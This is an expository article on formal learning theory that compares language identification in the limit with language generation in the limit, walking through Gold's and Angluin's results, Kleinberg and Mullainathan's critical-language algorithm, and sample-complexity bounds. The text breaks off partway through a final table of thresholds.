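# Language Generation in the Limit Versus Identification in the Limit

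## What do identification and generation ask of a learner?

Language identification in the limit and language generation in the limit are two mathematical models of learning from examples. In both, a learner sees only strings from an unknown language, one at a time. In identification, the learner has to work out which language the strings come from, while in generation it only has to produce new strings from that language. E. Mark Gold introduced the identification model in 1967, partly because of the question of how children learn to speak. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify, and few of the interesting ones qualify. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced the generation model in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), keeping Gold's set-up but changing the goal, and proved that a learner can succeed for every countable collection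 of infinite languages.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan had large language models in mind. The usual explanation for why such models write well is that text has statistical regularities, which a model can estimate from enough text. They agree that real systems should exploit these regularities, but they wanted to know whether generation needs them at all. Their mathematical model therefore contains no probabilities, and the examples may come in the least helpful order possible. The literature then grew quickly. By September 2026, *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) had formalized 30 papers, including Gold's and Angluin's, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks the proofs.

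### The game

A language here is any infinite set of strings from a countable universe, one whose members can be listed as u1, u2, u3 and so on. The strings could be sentences, computer programs or numbers. Most of the examples below use numbers, because the arguments don't depend on what the strings look like.

Before the game starts, both players know a list of candidate languages L1, L2, L3, …, called the collection. The collection can be any countable family, such as all the languages that context-free grammars can produce, and the same language may appear more than once under different indices. For the learner, knowing the list means being able to make membership queries, which tell it whether a string w belongs to L_i, for any w and any index i.

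The adversary now secretly picks one language K from the list, the target language. At each step it shows the learner one string of K. It may use any order and repeat strings, but every string of K must eventually appear, though there is no limit on how long the adversary can delay one. Such a sequence is an enumeration of K, and the sample S_t is the set of strings that have appeared in the first t steps. Identification would be hopeless without the requirement that every string appear, because an adversary whose target is all the integers could show only even numbers forever, and the learner could not distinguish this from a game in which K is the even numbers. The freedom to repeat strings matters less. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites a proof that banning repeats would not change what is possible for generation.

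After each example the learner produces an output, and nobody tells it whether the output was right. Nor can it ask whether a string belongs to K. It can ask about L5, and if L5 happens to be K then the answer is also an answer about K, but the learner has no way of knowing that. Everything it learns about the adversary's choice comes from the sample, and the sample contains no invalid strings. (Gold also studied learners who see invalid strings, labelled as such, and who have a far easier time identifying languages.)

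The adversary represents the worst case. A learner in this model is a fixed rule that turns samples into outputs, so an adversary who knows the rule can predict the learner's response to any sequence of examples and choose the most damaging sequence. A guarantee that holds against this adversary holds for every order in which the examples could arrive.

### Two goals

The two problems share all of this and differ in what the learner outputs.

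| | Identification in the limit | Generation in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output at step t | an index i, as a guess at K | a string |
| When the output is correct | L_i = K | the string is in K and not in S_t |
| When the learner succeeds | from some step t* on, every output is correct | from some step t* on, every output is correct |

A learner that succeeds "in the limit" may make any finite number of errors and need not know when it has made its last one. In a two-language collection from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, L1 contains all strings over some alphabet and L2 contains only those of even length. A learner can guess L2 until a string of odd length appears and then switch to L1 for good. This identifies the target language K in the limit, because the learner is right from the start if K is L2, and right from the first odd-length string, which must eventually appear, if K is L1. But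 while the learner has seen only even-length strings, it cannot know whether its guess of L2 is final, because the next string could have odd length.

The order of the quantifiers matters, and Li and Zhang's Lean definitions make it explicit. A single learner must work for every K in the collection and every enumeration of K, but t* may depend on both K and the enumeration. If the learner could also depend on K, identification would be trivial, because we could choose a learner that names K at every step regardless of the examples.

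Gold's definition is stricter than the table's because it requires the guesses to settle on a single index, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version lets the learner alternate between indices as long as each one names K. In *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, a survey of the classical theory, Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) show that this freedom gives computable learners some extra power. It does not affect the impossibility proofs below, because the adversary in them forces wrong guesses.

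A learner that can identify the languages in a collection can also generate from them. It takes its current guess L_i, checks the strings u1, u2, u3, … in order with membership queries, and outputs the first one that belongs to L_i and is missing from the sample. The search always ends because L_i is infinite, and once the guesses are right, the outputs are valid. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls generation the weaker objective in this sense. Generation is strictly weaker if there are collections that a learner can generate from but cannot identify, and two such collections appear below.

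Generation would be trivial if the output did not have to be new. Every example is in K, so a learner could repeat the first example forever without producing an invalid string or even knowing the list of candidates. Because the output must be new, the learner has to choose among strings it has not seen, and the candidates that fit the sample may differ in which of those strings they contain. This condition is also why the languages have to be infinite. Gold's framework allowed finite languages, but a generator for a finite K would eventually run out of new strings.

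This novelty requirement is modest. A string counts as new if it is not in the sample, even if it differs from an example by only one letter. A learner may therefore output the same string several steps in a row if the adversary has not yet shown it, although Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their method is easy to adjust so that it never repeats a string.

### Gold's and Angluin's results

Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify a collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Two of the most basic families in computer science are such collections, the regular languages (those that a finite automaton can recognise) and the context-free languages. Angluin's 1980 paper showed that a collection can be identified exactly when each language L in it has a *tell-tale*, a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the collection both contains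 T and is a proper subset of L. A learner that is a computer program also needs a procedure that lists the strings of a language's tell-tale, given the language's index. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) points out that the existence of tell-tales is not enough for such a learner.

The condition deals with guesses that are too large. If the guessed language is missing some string of K, that string will eventually appear and refute the guess. But if the guessed language properly contains K, every example fits it, and the learner will never have a reason to change it. To avoid this, the learner guesses, at each step, the first language on the list that contains the whole sample and whose tell-tale is already in the sample.

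To see that this works, let L_z be the first copy of K on the list and consider any earlier language L_i. If L_i lacks some string of K, that string eventually appears and rules L_i out. Otherwise, L_i properly contains K, so by definition the tell-tale of L_i cannot lie inside K. It therefore never lies inside the sample, and the learner never guesses L_i for long. Only finitely many languages come before L_z. Once the adversary has shown strings that rule out those lacking a string of K, along with the whole tell-tale of L_z, the learner always guesses L_z.

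Gold's theorem relies on finite languages, which the generation game excludes, but requiring every candidate to be infinite does not make identification feasible.

### The missing-number collection

Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive integers and every set that lacks exactly one of them: all but 1, all but 2, and so on. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses the same construction over all integers. Every candidate is infinite, and the collection is countable and easy to describe.

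No learner can identify it, because it fails Angluin's condition. The full set has no tell-tale, since for any finite set T of positive integers and any number n outside T, "all but n" contains T and is a proper subset of the full set. A direct argument is more instructive because it shows what the adversary does.

Suppose some learner could identify every language in the collection. The adversary starts by withholding 1 and presenting 2, 3, 4 and so on. If it did this forever, it would enumerate "all but 1", so the learner must guess "all but 1" at some step. As soon as it does, the adversary reveals 1, withholds the smallest number n it has not yet shown, and presents the numbers above n in order. If this went on forever, the adversary would enumerate "all but n", so the learner must eventually guess "all but n". The adversary then reveals n and repeats the process with the smallest number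 it still has not shown.

Each round ends after finitely many steps, and the adversary lists each withheld number at the start of the next round. The infinite sequence therefore contains every positive integer, so it is a valid enumeration of the full set, which is K. But the learner has guessed "all but n", for one n after another, infinitely many times, and each of those guesses was wrong. The learner therefore never reaches a step after which it is always right, which contradicts the assumption that it could identify every language in the collection.

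One possible learner guesses "all positive integers" by default, and switches to "all but n" when n is the smallest missing number and it has seen at least 100 numbers larger than n. If K lacks a number, the learner will eventually find it. But if K is the full set, the adversary can present 2 to 101, which makes the learner guess "all but 1". It then reveals 1 and presents 103 to 202, which makes the learner guess "all but 102". The adversary can repeat this forever, so the learner never settles on the right guess. Raising the threshold from 100 to a million only makes the adversary wait longer. A learner that never switched would avoid this problem but would fail whenever a number was missing.

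More computing power would not help either, since the argument makes no assumption about how the learner arrives at its guesses. However much it computes, the learner cannot tell whether the adversary is withholding a number temporarily or forever.

Adding a single candidate can make identification impossible. Lange and colleagues mention that a learner can identify the collection of "all but n" sets if the full set is not included. The learner guesses that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. If K is "all but n", this guess is right once 1 to n − 1 have all appeared, because n never does. But if the full set is added to the candidates, K may be the full set, and the adversary can present 1, 2, 3, 4, … in order. The same learner then guesses "all but 2", "all but 3", "all but 4", "all but 5", and is wrong at every step.

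Generation from the missing-number collection, with the full set included, is easy. The learner outputs one more than the largest example it has seen, which is always a new number. If K is the full set, every output is valid. If K is "all but n", the only invalid output is n, which the learner gives only while the largest example is n − 1. The adversary must eventually show a number above n, and every output after that is also above n.

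Suppose the missing number is 8 and the examples begin 3, 7, 2, 12. The learner outputs 4, 8, 8, 13. It mistakenly outputs 8 twice because the 2 leaves the largest example unchanged. Once it sees the 12, it makes no more mistakes, but it never finds out that 8 was one. After these four examples, K could lack 8, or 5, or nothing, and the learner cannot tell which.

Any two of these candidates agree on all but one or two numbers. An identifier has to settle those disagreements, and the adversary can prevent it from ever doing so, but a generator can move on to other numbers.

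### Arithmetic progressions and closure

This also works when valid numbers are sparse, as they are in most of the languages in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own example. The universe here is all the integers, including the negative ones. For any integer a and any positive step b, the collection contains the one-way progression a, a + b, a + 2b, … and the two-way progression that also continues downwards from a without end. With a step of 1,000, only one integer in a thousand can be valid.

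Identification fails here for much the same reason as before. The adversary uses progressions with step 1 and proceeds in rounds. Suppose it has shown exactly the integers from −s to some j. It next shows −(s + 1), then j + 1, j + 2 and so on. If it continued this way forever, K would be the one-way progression that starts at −(s + 1), so the learner must eventually guess that progression. When it does, the adversary starts a new round by showing −(s + 2). Over infinitely many rounds the adversary shows every integer, so K is the two-way progression of all integers, but the learner has guessed a one-way progression infinitely often. In Angluin's terms, the set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers is contained in the one-way progression that starts at its smallest member.

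Two examples are enough for a generator. Suppose the learner has seen 7 and 19. The step of K must divide their difference, 12, so it is 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. In every case K contains 31, 43, 55 and all further numbers at intervals of 12, so the learner can safely output any of these that the adversary has not yet shown. It cannot be sure of 13, which is not in K if the step is 4 or 12, or of −5, which is not in K if K is a one-way progression starting at 7. In general, if the learner has seen two examples i < j with difference b = j − i, K must contain the whole progression i, i + b, i + 2b, …, which is infinite, so the learner never runs out of safe outputs. It still does not know which progression K is, and by the previous argument there are enumerations from which no learner can ever determine this.

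Kleinberg and Mullainathan turn this reasoning into a general notion. A candidate language is *consistent* with the sample if it contains every example seen so far. The *closure* of the sample is the set of strings that all consistent languages have in common:

closure of S_t = the intersection of all L_i in the collection with S_t ⊆ L_i.

All the examples come from K, so K is always consistent and the closure always lies inside it. Any string in the closure that is not yet in the sample is therefore a correct output, and the learner knows this when it produces the string.

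In the progression example, the closure of {7, 19} is the set 7, 19, 31, 43, …. Every consistent progression contains these numbers, and the one-way progression from 7 with step 12 contains nothing else. More examples can enlarge the closure but never shrink it, because they can only rule out consistent languages. If 10 appears next, the step has to divide 3, and the closure grows to 7, 10, 13, 16, ….

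In a geometric counterpart, the adversary chooses a hidden convex region in the plane and shows the learner points from it. No finite number of points determines the region's boundary. But every convex region that contains those points also contains their convex hull, the smallest convex shape around them. Given two distinct points, the learner can therefore keep naming new points in the hull forever, and all of them will be in the hidden region.

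The closure may contain no new strings for the learner to output, as the missing-number collection shows. For any finite sample of positive integers and any number n outside it, "all but n" is still a consistent candidate, so n is not in the closure. The closure is therefore just the sample itself, however many examples the learner has seen, and the learner can't be certain that any new number is correct. Each time it outputs one more than the largest example, it could be wrong. The rule still succeeds because at most one number can ever be wrong, and the largest example eventually exceeds it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm also has to output strings that the learner can't yet be certain are correct.

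## How can a learner generate valid strings without knowing the language?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a short proof that every countable collection allows generation in the limit. The proof is easiest to follow after seeing why two more obvious methods fail.

### Two methods that fail

A learner could generate only strings in the closure, which are certain to be valid. This works for arithmetic progressions and for every finite collection, but in the missing-number collection the closure never contains a new string.

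The learner avoided this problem by outputting one more than the largest example, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe another collection that needs a different trick. Each candidate is a one-way arithmetic progression plus an arbitrary finite set of integers, such as 5, 8, 11, 14, … together with −40, 6 and 100. The closure doesn't help here either. For any sample and any integer j outside it, one candidate consists of the sample and all the integers from j + 1 upwards. This candidate fits the sample and lacks j, so j is not in the closure.

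A learner can still succeed by taking the two largest examples, i < j, and outputting j + (j − i). There are only finitely many extra integers, so the adversary must eventually show two members of the progression larger than all of them. From then on, the two largest examples both belong to the progression, and so does the output. But this rule does not carry over to other families, such as the regular languages. A general method can use only the list of candidates and the sample.

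The learner could try the candidates on the list in order, treating each as the target until some example falls outside it. The target K is on the list at some index z, and a learner that reached L_z would stay there and produce only valid strings.

But the learner may never reach K. Suppose the missing-number list starts with the full set as L1, followed by "all but 1", "all but 2" and so on. If K is "all but 8", every example fits the full set, so the learner never leaves L1. If it always outputs the smallest number it has not seen, it will output 8 at every step once the adversary has shown 1 to 7. In general, the learner gets stuck at the first language on the list that contains K, even if that language is much larger. No refinement can make the learner always end up at K, because it would then identify K, which is impossible for this collection.

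Since the danger comes from languages that are too large, the learner should prefer small ones. If one consistent language contains another, any new string from the smaller one also belongs to the larger one, so the smaller one is the safer choice. But there may be no smallest consistent language. For example, if the i-th candidate consists of 1 and all the numbers from i upwards, and the only example so far is 1, then every candidate is consistent and each one contains the next. In the missing-number collection, there are instead infinitely many smallest languages, because for every unseen n, "all but n" is consistent and contains no other candidate. If K is "all but 8", every one of these languages except K contains the invalid number 8.

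### Critical languages

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's solution is to compare each language only with those that come before it on the list. They call L_n *critical* at step t if it is consistent and is a subset of every consistent language before it:

S_t ⊆ L_n, and L_n ⊆ L_i for every i < n with S_t ⊆ L_i.

Each language has only finitely many predecessors on the list, so infinite descending chains are no longer a problem. The first consistent language is always critical, because there is no earlier consistent language to compare it with.

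In the missing-number collection, suppose the sample is {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}. The full set is critical because it comes first. "All but 4" is also critical, since the full set is the only consistent language before it. "All but 7" is consistent but not critical, because it contains 4 and so is not a subset of "all but 4". With this ordering, the critical languages are always the full set and "all but n", where n is the smallest number missing from the sample.

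The target K need not be critical at the start. For example, if K is the full set and "all but 1" comes before it on the list, K is not critical until the adversary shows 1. The proof begins by showing that K becomes critical after finitely many steps.

**K becomes critical and stays critical.** Let L_z be the first copy of K on the list. Some of the languages before L_z contain all of K, and these cannot prevent K from being critical. Each of the others lacks some string of K, and it becomes permanently inconsistent once the adversary shows that string, as it eventually must. Since only finitely many languages come before L_z, all those lacking part of K are inconsistent by some step t⁺. From then on, every consistent language before L_z contains K. Since K is always consistent, it is critical from t⁺ onwards.

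The critical languages form a chain in which each one contains the next. If L_i and L_j are both critical and i < j, then L_i is consistent and comes before L_j, so L_j ⊆ L_i by the definition of critical.

**The highest-indexed critical language is eventually a subset of K.** At step t, the learner picks the critical language with the highest index among the first t languages on the list. It outputs the first string in that language, in the order u1, u2, u3, …, that is not in the sample. If none of the first t languages is consistent, it outputs any string. Once t has reached both z and t⁺, K is one of the critical languages among the first t. The learner therefore picks either K or a critical language later in the list, which is a subset of K by nesting. The language it picks is infinite, so it contains a string that is not in the sample. Every output from this step on is therefore new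 and valid, which proves the theorem.

The learner looks at only the first t languages at step t because there may be infinitely many critical languages, in which case none has the highest index. The limit cannot be fixed, since K's index might be higher than the limit. Any limit that grows without bound would work.

Angluin's method for identification also relies on there being only finitely many languages before K. But an identifier has to use tell-tales to rule out the larger languages among them. In generation, those languages can remain critical forever, because the learner picks a language further down the chain. It may go past K and pick one that is too small, which would be a wrong guess in identification but does no harm in generation.

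Li and Zhang needed only about 330 lines of Lean, on top of their shared definitions, to formalize this version of the argument. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser definition, in which a consistent language is critical if it is a subset of every *critical* language before it. Suppose the list begins with the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the only example is 12. Under the original definition, the multiples of 4 are not critical because they are not a subset of the multiples of 3. The looser definition ignores the multiples of 3, which are not critical themselves, so the multiples of 4 are critical. The proof works for both definitions, but the looser one makes the learner's choice steadier. Unless the learner starts looking at more languages, it changes its choice only when an example falls outside the language it is using.

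### A small example

Let L1 be all positive integers, L2 the multiples of 2, L3 the multiples of 4, and in general L_i the multiples of 2^(i−1). The target K is L2, the even numbers, and the examples begin 8, 4, 12, 2.

| Step | New example | Critical languages among the first t | Language used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | L1 | L1 | 1 (invalid) |
| 2 | 4 | L1, L2 | L2 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | L1, L2, L3 | L3 | 16 |
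| 4 | 2 | L1, L2 | L2 | 6 |

At step 1 the learner looks only at L1 and outputs an odd number. At step 2 it reaches K. At step 3 it goes past K to L3, because 8, 4 and 12 are all multiples of 4, and outputs 16, the smallest multiple of 4 it has not seen. Its guess at the language is wrong, but the output is valid because 16 is even. The 2 at step 4 is not a multiple of 4, so it rules out L3 and every language after it, and the learner uses L2 from then on.

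This collection only illustrates the steps, because a learner can handle it without critical languages. The learner could identify K in the limit by always guessing the multiples of the largest power of two that divides every example. The learner could also use closure. After the single example 8, the consistent languages are L1 to L4, which all contain the multiples of 8, so 16 would have been a safe first output.

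### The missing-number collection

Take the list that starts with the full set, and suppose the examples begin 2, 3, 5, 6, 1, 8, 9.

At step 1 the learner uses the full set and outputs 1. At steps 2 to 4 the smallest missing number is 1, so the learner uses "all but 1" and outputs 4 each time. At step 5 the adversary shows 1. The smallest missing number is now 4, so the learner switches to "all but 4" and outputs 7 at steps 5, 6 and 7.

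If K is "all but 4", the three 4s were errors, and the learner will make no more. It will use "all but 4" forever, because 4 never appears in the input.

If K is the full set, none of the outputs was an error. The adversary will eventually show 4, perhaps at step 8, and the learner will then move to "all but 7" and output 10. The adversary can continue with 11, 12, 7, then 14, 15, 10, and so on, always revealing one withheld number while keeping a larger one back. The learner then goes through "all but 1", "all but 4", "all but 7", "all but 10" and so on without end, and never uses K itself after the first step.

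An identifier fails under much the same strategy. The generator's guesses are just as wrong, but every set it generates from is a subset of K, so every output is valid.

### Using only membership queries

To find the critical languages, the learner has to check whether one infinite language is a subset of another. It cannot do this with membership queries, because each query tests only one string, and two languages may agree on the first million strings and differ on the next. The argument so far shows that a suitable rule for choosing outputs exists, but not that a computer could follow it using the queries the game allows.

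Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore replace whole languages with finite prefixes. L[m] denotes the members of L among the first m strings of the universe, u1 to u_m. A learner can check whether L_n[m] ⊆ L_i[m] with at most 2m membership queries. A language L_n is *(t, m)-critical* if it is consistent at step t and L_n[m] ⊆ L_i[m] for every consistent L_i with i < n.

A critical language is (t, m)-critical for every m, because a subset remains a subset when both languages are cut off at the same point. From step t⁺ on, K is therefore (t, m)-critical for every m. A language that is (t, m)-critical for some m may not be critical, because the subset relation can hold on a short prefix and fail on a longer one. As m increases, a language can stop being (t, m)-critical but cannot become so, because a string that breaks the subset relation is also in every longer prefix.

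At step t the learner starts with an m large enough to cover all the examples seen so far, and at least as large as the m on which the previous step ended. It works out which of the first t languages are consistent, which takes at most t² queries by the count in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). It then repeats the following:

1. Increase m by one.
2. Find the (t, m)-critical language with the highest index among the first t.
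3. If this language has a member among u1, …, u_m that is not in the sample, output the first such string and stop. Otherwise, go back to 1.

The search always ends, even though the language in the second instruction can change as m grows. Languages only drop out as m grows, so each change is to a lower index. The index starts at t or lower and can't fall below 1, so there are at most t − 1 changes. After the last change, the learner is searching a single infinite language, so it eventually finds a string that is not in the sample. It can't tell which change is the last, but it doesn't need to, because it stops as soon as it finds such a string.

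In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own worked example, the learner first sees strings 2, 5, 8, 10 and 12. At step 5 it starts with L5, which looks like a subset of the earlier consistent languages, L2 and L3, when only strings up to 12 are checked. The learner finds nothing to output at string 13. String 14 belongs to L5 but not to L3, so the learner drops L5 and returns to L3, where it finds string 15 and outputs it. In the powers-of-two example, the search gives the same four outputs as before. At step 3 it checks 13, 14 and 15 before reaching 16.

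The proof that the outputs are eventually valid hardly changes. Once t reaches both z and t⁺, K is (t, m)-critical, so the language L_n that the learner ends on is either K or a later language on the list. Critical languages are nested on prefixes, so L_n[m] ⊆ K[m]. The output is in L_n[m], so it is also in K. The rest of L_n may well contain invalid strings, but the learner only uses the part it has checked.

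The same search also works when the output must begin with a prompt that the adversary supplies, provided every candidate contains arbitrarily long continuations of that prompt. Charikar and Pabbaraju describe a different, simple algorithm that has a stronger guarantee on the number of examples, but a learner cannot carry it out with membership queries alone.

### Why the learner never knows that it has succeeded

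The proof guarantees valid outputs once t reaches both z and t⁺, but the learner knows neither number. It does not know K's position on the list, and it cannot tell whether an earlier language that still fits the sample contains all of K or lacks a string of K that the adversary has not yet shown.

In the missing-number example above, the games for the full set and for "all but 4" were identical for seven steps. The learner had made three errors in one and none in the other, and could not tell which game it was in.

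A more capable learner might be able to tell when its output is valid. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) showed when this is possible in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*. At each step, their learner outputs an infinite set of strings and can declare the set valid. It may do so only if the set lies inside every language consistent with the sample, and it must do so at some point for every target and every enumeration. They call a collection *certifiably generatable* if some learner meets these conditions.

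They proved that a collection has this property exactly when every language K in it contains a finite set of strings T_K such that the languages containing T_K have infinitely many strings in common. This means the closure must become infinite after finitely many examples. If it does, the learner can output the closure and declare it valid. Conversely, any infinite set the learner can justifiably declare valid lies inside every consistent language, and therefore inside the closure, so the closure must be infinite too. A learner can therefore recognise its success in exactly those collections where it could rely on the closure.

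The missing-number collection is not one of them. Removing the full set from the list makes identification possible, but the closure of a finite sample is still just the sample. So even a learner that eventually names K correctly at every step may never be able to establish that any infinite set of outputs is valid.

When the collection includes the full set, no learner can always settle on one infinite set of valid outputs, even if it need not know when it has settled. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* proves this by contradiction. Suppose some learner always settled. When K is the full set, there must be a finite sequence of examples after which no further examples would change the learner's output set G. Otherwise, the adversary could list all the positive integers in an order that kept changing the output set, and the learner would never settle. Now choose a number n in G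 that has not yet appeared. The examples so far are also consistent with "all but n". If that is the target, the learner will still keep G forever, even though n is invalid. So any learner that generates infinite sets in the limit for this collection must be prepared to keep changing them, and the endless changes of language in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm are not a defect.

### Why the outputs can become sparse

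The learner never knows whether it has reached K, so it has to keep going down the list. In the powers-of-two example, an adversary whose target K is L2, the even numbers, could start by showing only multiples of 32. By step 6 the learner would be using L6, the multiples of 32. The adversary must eventually show 2, which sends the learner back to L2. In other collections the learner never returns to K. Kleinberg and Wei (2025) note in *Density Measures for Language Generation* that in many simple cases the algorithm uses K itself at only finitely many steps.

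Cai and colleagues give an example where this makes the learner miss almost all of the language. Let L_i consist of the numbers 1 to i and all numbers from 2^i up. L_1 is the set of all positive integers, L_2 lacks only 3, and L_3 lacks 4 to 7. The target is L_1, and the adversary shows 1, 2, 3, … in order.

At step t the sample is {1, …, t}. Of the languages before L_t, only L1 is still consistent, because each L_j in between lacks j + 1, which is in the sample. L_t contains the whole sample and is a subset of L1, so it is critical. The learner uses L_t and outputs its smallest number that has not appeared, which is 2^t, so the outputs are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The learner never makes an error, but it produces only 19 of the first million positive integers, and the fraction it produces tends to zero as the range grows.

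Each L_t in this example lacks only finitely many numbers, but the languages can also be sparse. Suppose L1 stays the same and, for i ≥ 2, L_i consists of the numbers 1 to i and the multiples of 2^i. Given the same examples in the same order, the learner uses L_t at step t and gives the same outputs as before. But L_t now contains only about one in every 2^t positive integers, so the learner chooses from an ever thinner part of K.

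Going down the list more slowly does not solve the problem. Cai and colleagues point out that if the learner looks at only about log t languages at step t, or at any other number that keeps growing, an adversary can still use a similar example to reduce the learner's share of K to zero. Stopping altogether would be worse, because K might be further down the list than the learner has looked.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the two stages of the process to two failures of generative models. Early on, the learner uses languages that are too large and outputs strings that fit some candidate but not K, which resembles hallucination. Later, it reduces errors by using smaller and smaller languages, which resembles mode collapse, where a model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They also compare the process to how people pick up the way a new community speaks. Newcomers are adventurous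 at first and make mistakes, then become more conservative in what they say over the years.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every generator must lose breadth in this way. Kleinberg and Wei partly answered this with a different algorithm, whose outputs always make up at least a fixed positive share of K.

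## How many examples, and how much computation and memory, are needed?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm is guaranteed to stop making mistakes eventually, but the guarantee doesn't include a limit on how many examples this takes. For some collections, a number of examples is known in advance after which every output will be valid.

### A bound for finite collections

For a finite collection of infinite languages, let m* be the size of the largest finite intersection of one or more of the languages, or 0 if no such intersection is finite. A learner needs at most m* + 1 distinct examples, because the closure, which is the intersection of all languages in the collection that contain those examples, is then infinite and the learner can output new strings from it forever.

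The closure contains the whole sample, so it has at least m* + 1 members. If it were finite, it would be a finite intersection with more than m* members, which contradicts the choice of m*.

For example, let L1 be the even numbers plus 1, 3 and 5, and let L2 be the odd numbers. Their intersection is {1, 3, 5}, so m* = 3 and four distinct examples suffice, because at least one of them must lie outside {1, 3, 5}. If that example is even, only L1 remains, and if it is odd and above 5, only L2 remains.

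Three examples are not enough. If the adversary shows 1, 3 and 5, every other number belongs to just one of the two languages. If the learner then outputs 2, the adversary can make L2 the target, and if the learner outputs 7, the adversary can make L1 the target. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument. The adversary shows every string in the largest finite intersection. Any new string is then missing from at least one of the languages that form this intersection, and the adversary can make that language the target. So every learner needs at least m* + 1 examples.

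Identification has no such bound, even for two languages. If the candidates are again the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings, both fit any number of even-length examples, so whichever one the learner names, K may be the other. Giving each language its own bound does not help, because the adversary can show as many even-length strings as the larger bound requires. A generator can succeed on this pair from the start by outputting even-length strings.

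If the overlap between two candidates is infinite, the adversary can delay identification of K for as long as it likes, but the learner always has safe strings to output. A large but finite overlap can cause problems for generation, because the learner may run out of safe strings before it knows which candidate is right.

### Uniform and non-uniform generation

Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) extended this analysis to infinite collections. They call a collection *uniformly generatable* if some learner outputs only new valid strings once it has seen T distinct examples, where T is the same for every target and every order of the examples. They call it *non-uniformly generatable* if T may depend on the target K, but not on the order. Generation in the limit is weaker than both, because the adversary may be able to delay the last mistake arbitrarily long by choosing a different order.

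Their *closure dimension* is the size of the largest finite sample whose closure is also finite. It equals the size of the largest finite intersection of candidates, so for a finite collection it is m*. If such samples can be arbitrarily large, the closure dimension is infinite. A collection is uniformly generatable exactly when its closure dimension d is finite, and the learner then needs d + 1 examples. The proof is the same as for finite collections.

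Some infinite collections pass this test. The arithmetic progressions, where two examples were enough, have closure dimension 1, because the closure of a single integer is just that integer.

The missing-number collection fails this condition because the closure of every finite sample is the sample itself, so the closure dimension is infinite. Whatever bound T is set on the number of examples, the adversary can show the learner T numbers, wait for it to output a new number n, and make "all but n" the target.

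But the collection is non-uniformly generatable. The learner that outputs one more than the largest example is safe once it has seen a number above the missing number n. Only n − 1 positive integers are smaller than n, so n distinct examples suffice. Having n − 1 examples may not be enough, because if the adversary has shown exactly 1 to n − 1, the learner outputs n.

### Every countable collection has a bound for each language

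Li, Raman and Tewari proved that every countable collection is non-uniformly generatable, as did Charikar and Pabbaraju independently. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does not achieve non-uniform generation. Suppose L1 consists of the odd numbers and the multiples of 4, and the target, L2, consists of the even numbers. As long as the adversary shows only multiples of 4, L1 is consistent and L2 is not a subset of it, so L2 is not critical. The learner keeps using L1 and outputs 1, which is invalid. The adversary can keep this up for a million steps before it shows 2.

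Charikar and Pabbaraju's learner avoids this by intersecting languages where it can. At step t it starts with the set I of all strings and goes through L1 to L_t in order. If L_i is consistent and I ∩ L_i is infinite, it replaces I with I ∩ L_i. Otherwise it skips L_i. At the end it outputs a new string from I. In the example, I becomes L1 and then L1 ∩ L2, the set of multiples of 4. From step 2 on, the learner's outputs are valid whichever of the two languages is the target.

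The number of examples it needs depends on a quantity m(L_i), defined like m* but using only the first i languages and only intersections that include L_i. If the target is L_i, the learner makes no mistakes once it has seen

max(i, m(L_i) + 1)

distinct examples. By then it has taken at least i steps, so it considers L_i, which is consistent because it is the target. When the learner reaches L_i, the set I ∩ L_i is an intersection of consistent languages among the first i, and it contains the whole sample. It therefore has more than m(L_i) members. If it were finite, this would contradict the definition of m(L_i), so it is infinite, and the learner keeps it. Later languages can only shrink I further inside L_i, and I always stays infinite.

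The method requires the learner to know whether an intersection of candidate languages is infinite, which it can't determine from membership queries alone. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that no deterministic learner that uses only membership queries can non-uniformly generate from every collection, even if each collection has just two languages.

In their proof, the adversary constructs the languages L0 and L1 while the learner is running. At each step it adds a fresh string to both languages and shows it to the learner. Whenever the learner asks about or outputs an unplaced string, the adversary adds that string to only one of the two languages, alternating between them, and answers any question accordingly. Every new string that the learner outputs is therefore in exactly one of the languages.

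Suppose the learner had a threshold for each language. Once it has seen enough examples to pass both thresholds, the adversary waits for the learner's next output and chooses as the target the language that lacks this string. The adversary is allowed to do this because all the examples so far are in both languages. The learner has then made a mistake after passing the target's threshold. It can avoid this only by asking queries forever at some step, but then it fails because it never produces an output.

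This is consistent with the bound for finite collections, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan achieve with membership queries, because their learner receives m* in advance and is told whether all the candidates have infinitely many strings in common. A learner should wait for d + 1 examples if two languages share only d strings, but search for another common string if they share infinitely many. If it doesn't know which case it is in, it may search for a string that does not exist. With membership queries alone, it can still generate in the limit, but it cannot guarantee a deadline that is independent of the order of the examples.

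### Improving the thresholds

The thresholds depend on the order of the list, and no order is best for every language. For any single candidate L, a learner needs only one example if it generates from L until some example rules L out, but it can't do this for all candidates at once. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Pareto-optimal Non-uniform Language Generation*, therefore looked for Pareto-optimal thresholds, meaning that no learner can lower one without raising another.

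A simplified version of their example shows that the original thresholds can fall short of this. Suppose four languages contain these numbers, and each also has infinitely many strings that no other language contains:

| Language | Shared numbers | Threshold in the order L1, L2, L3, L4 | Threshold in the order L1, L3, L4, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 1 to 300 | 101 | 101 |
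| L3 | 101 to 200 | 101 | 2 |
| L4 | 201 to 300 | 101 | 3 |

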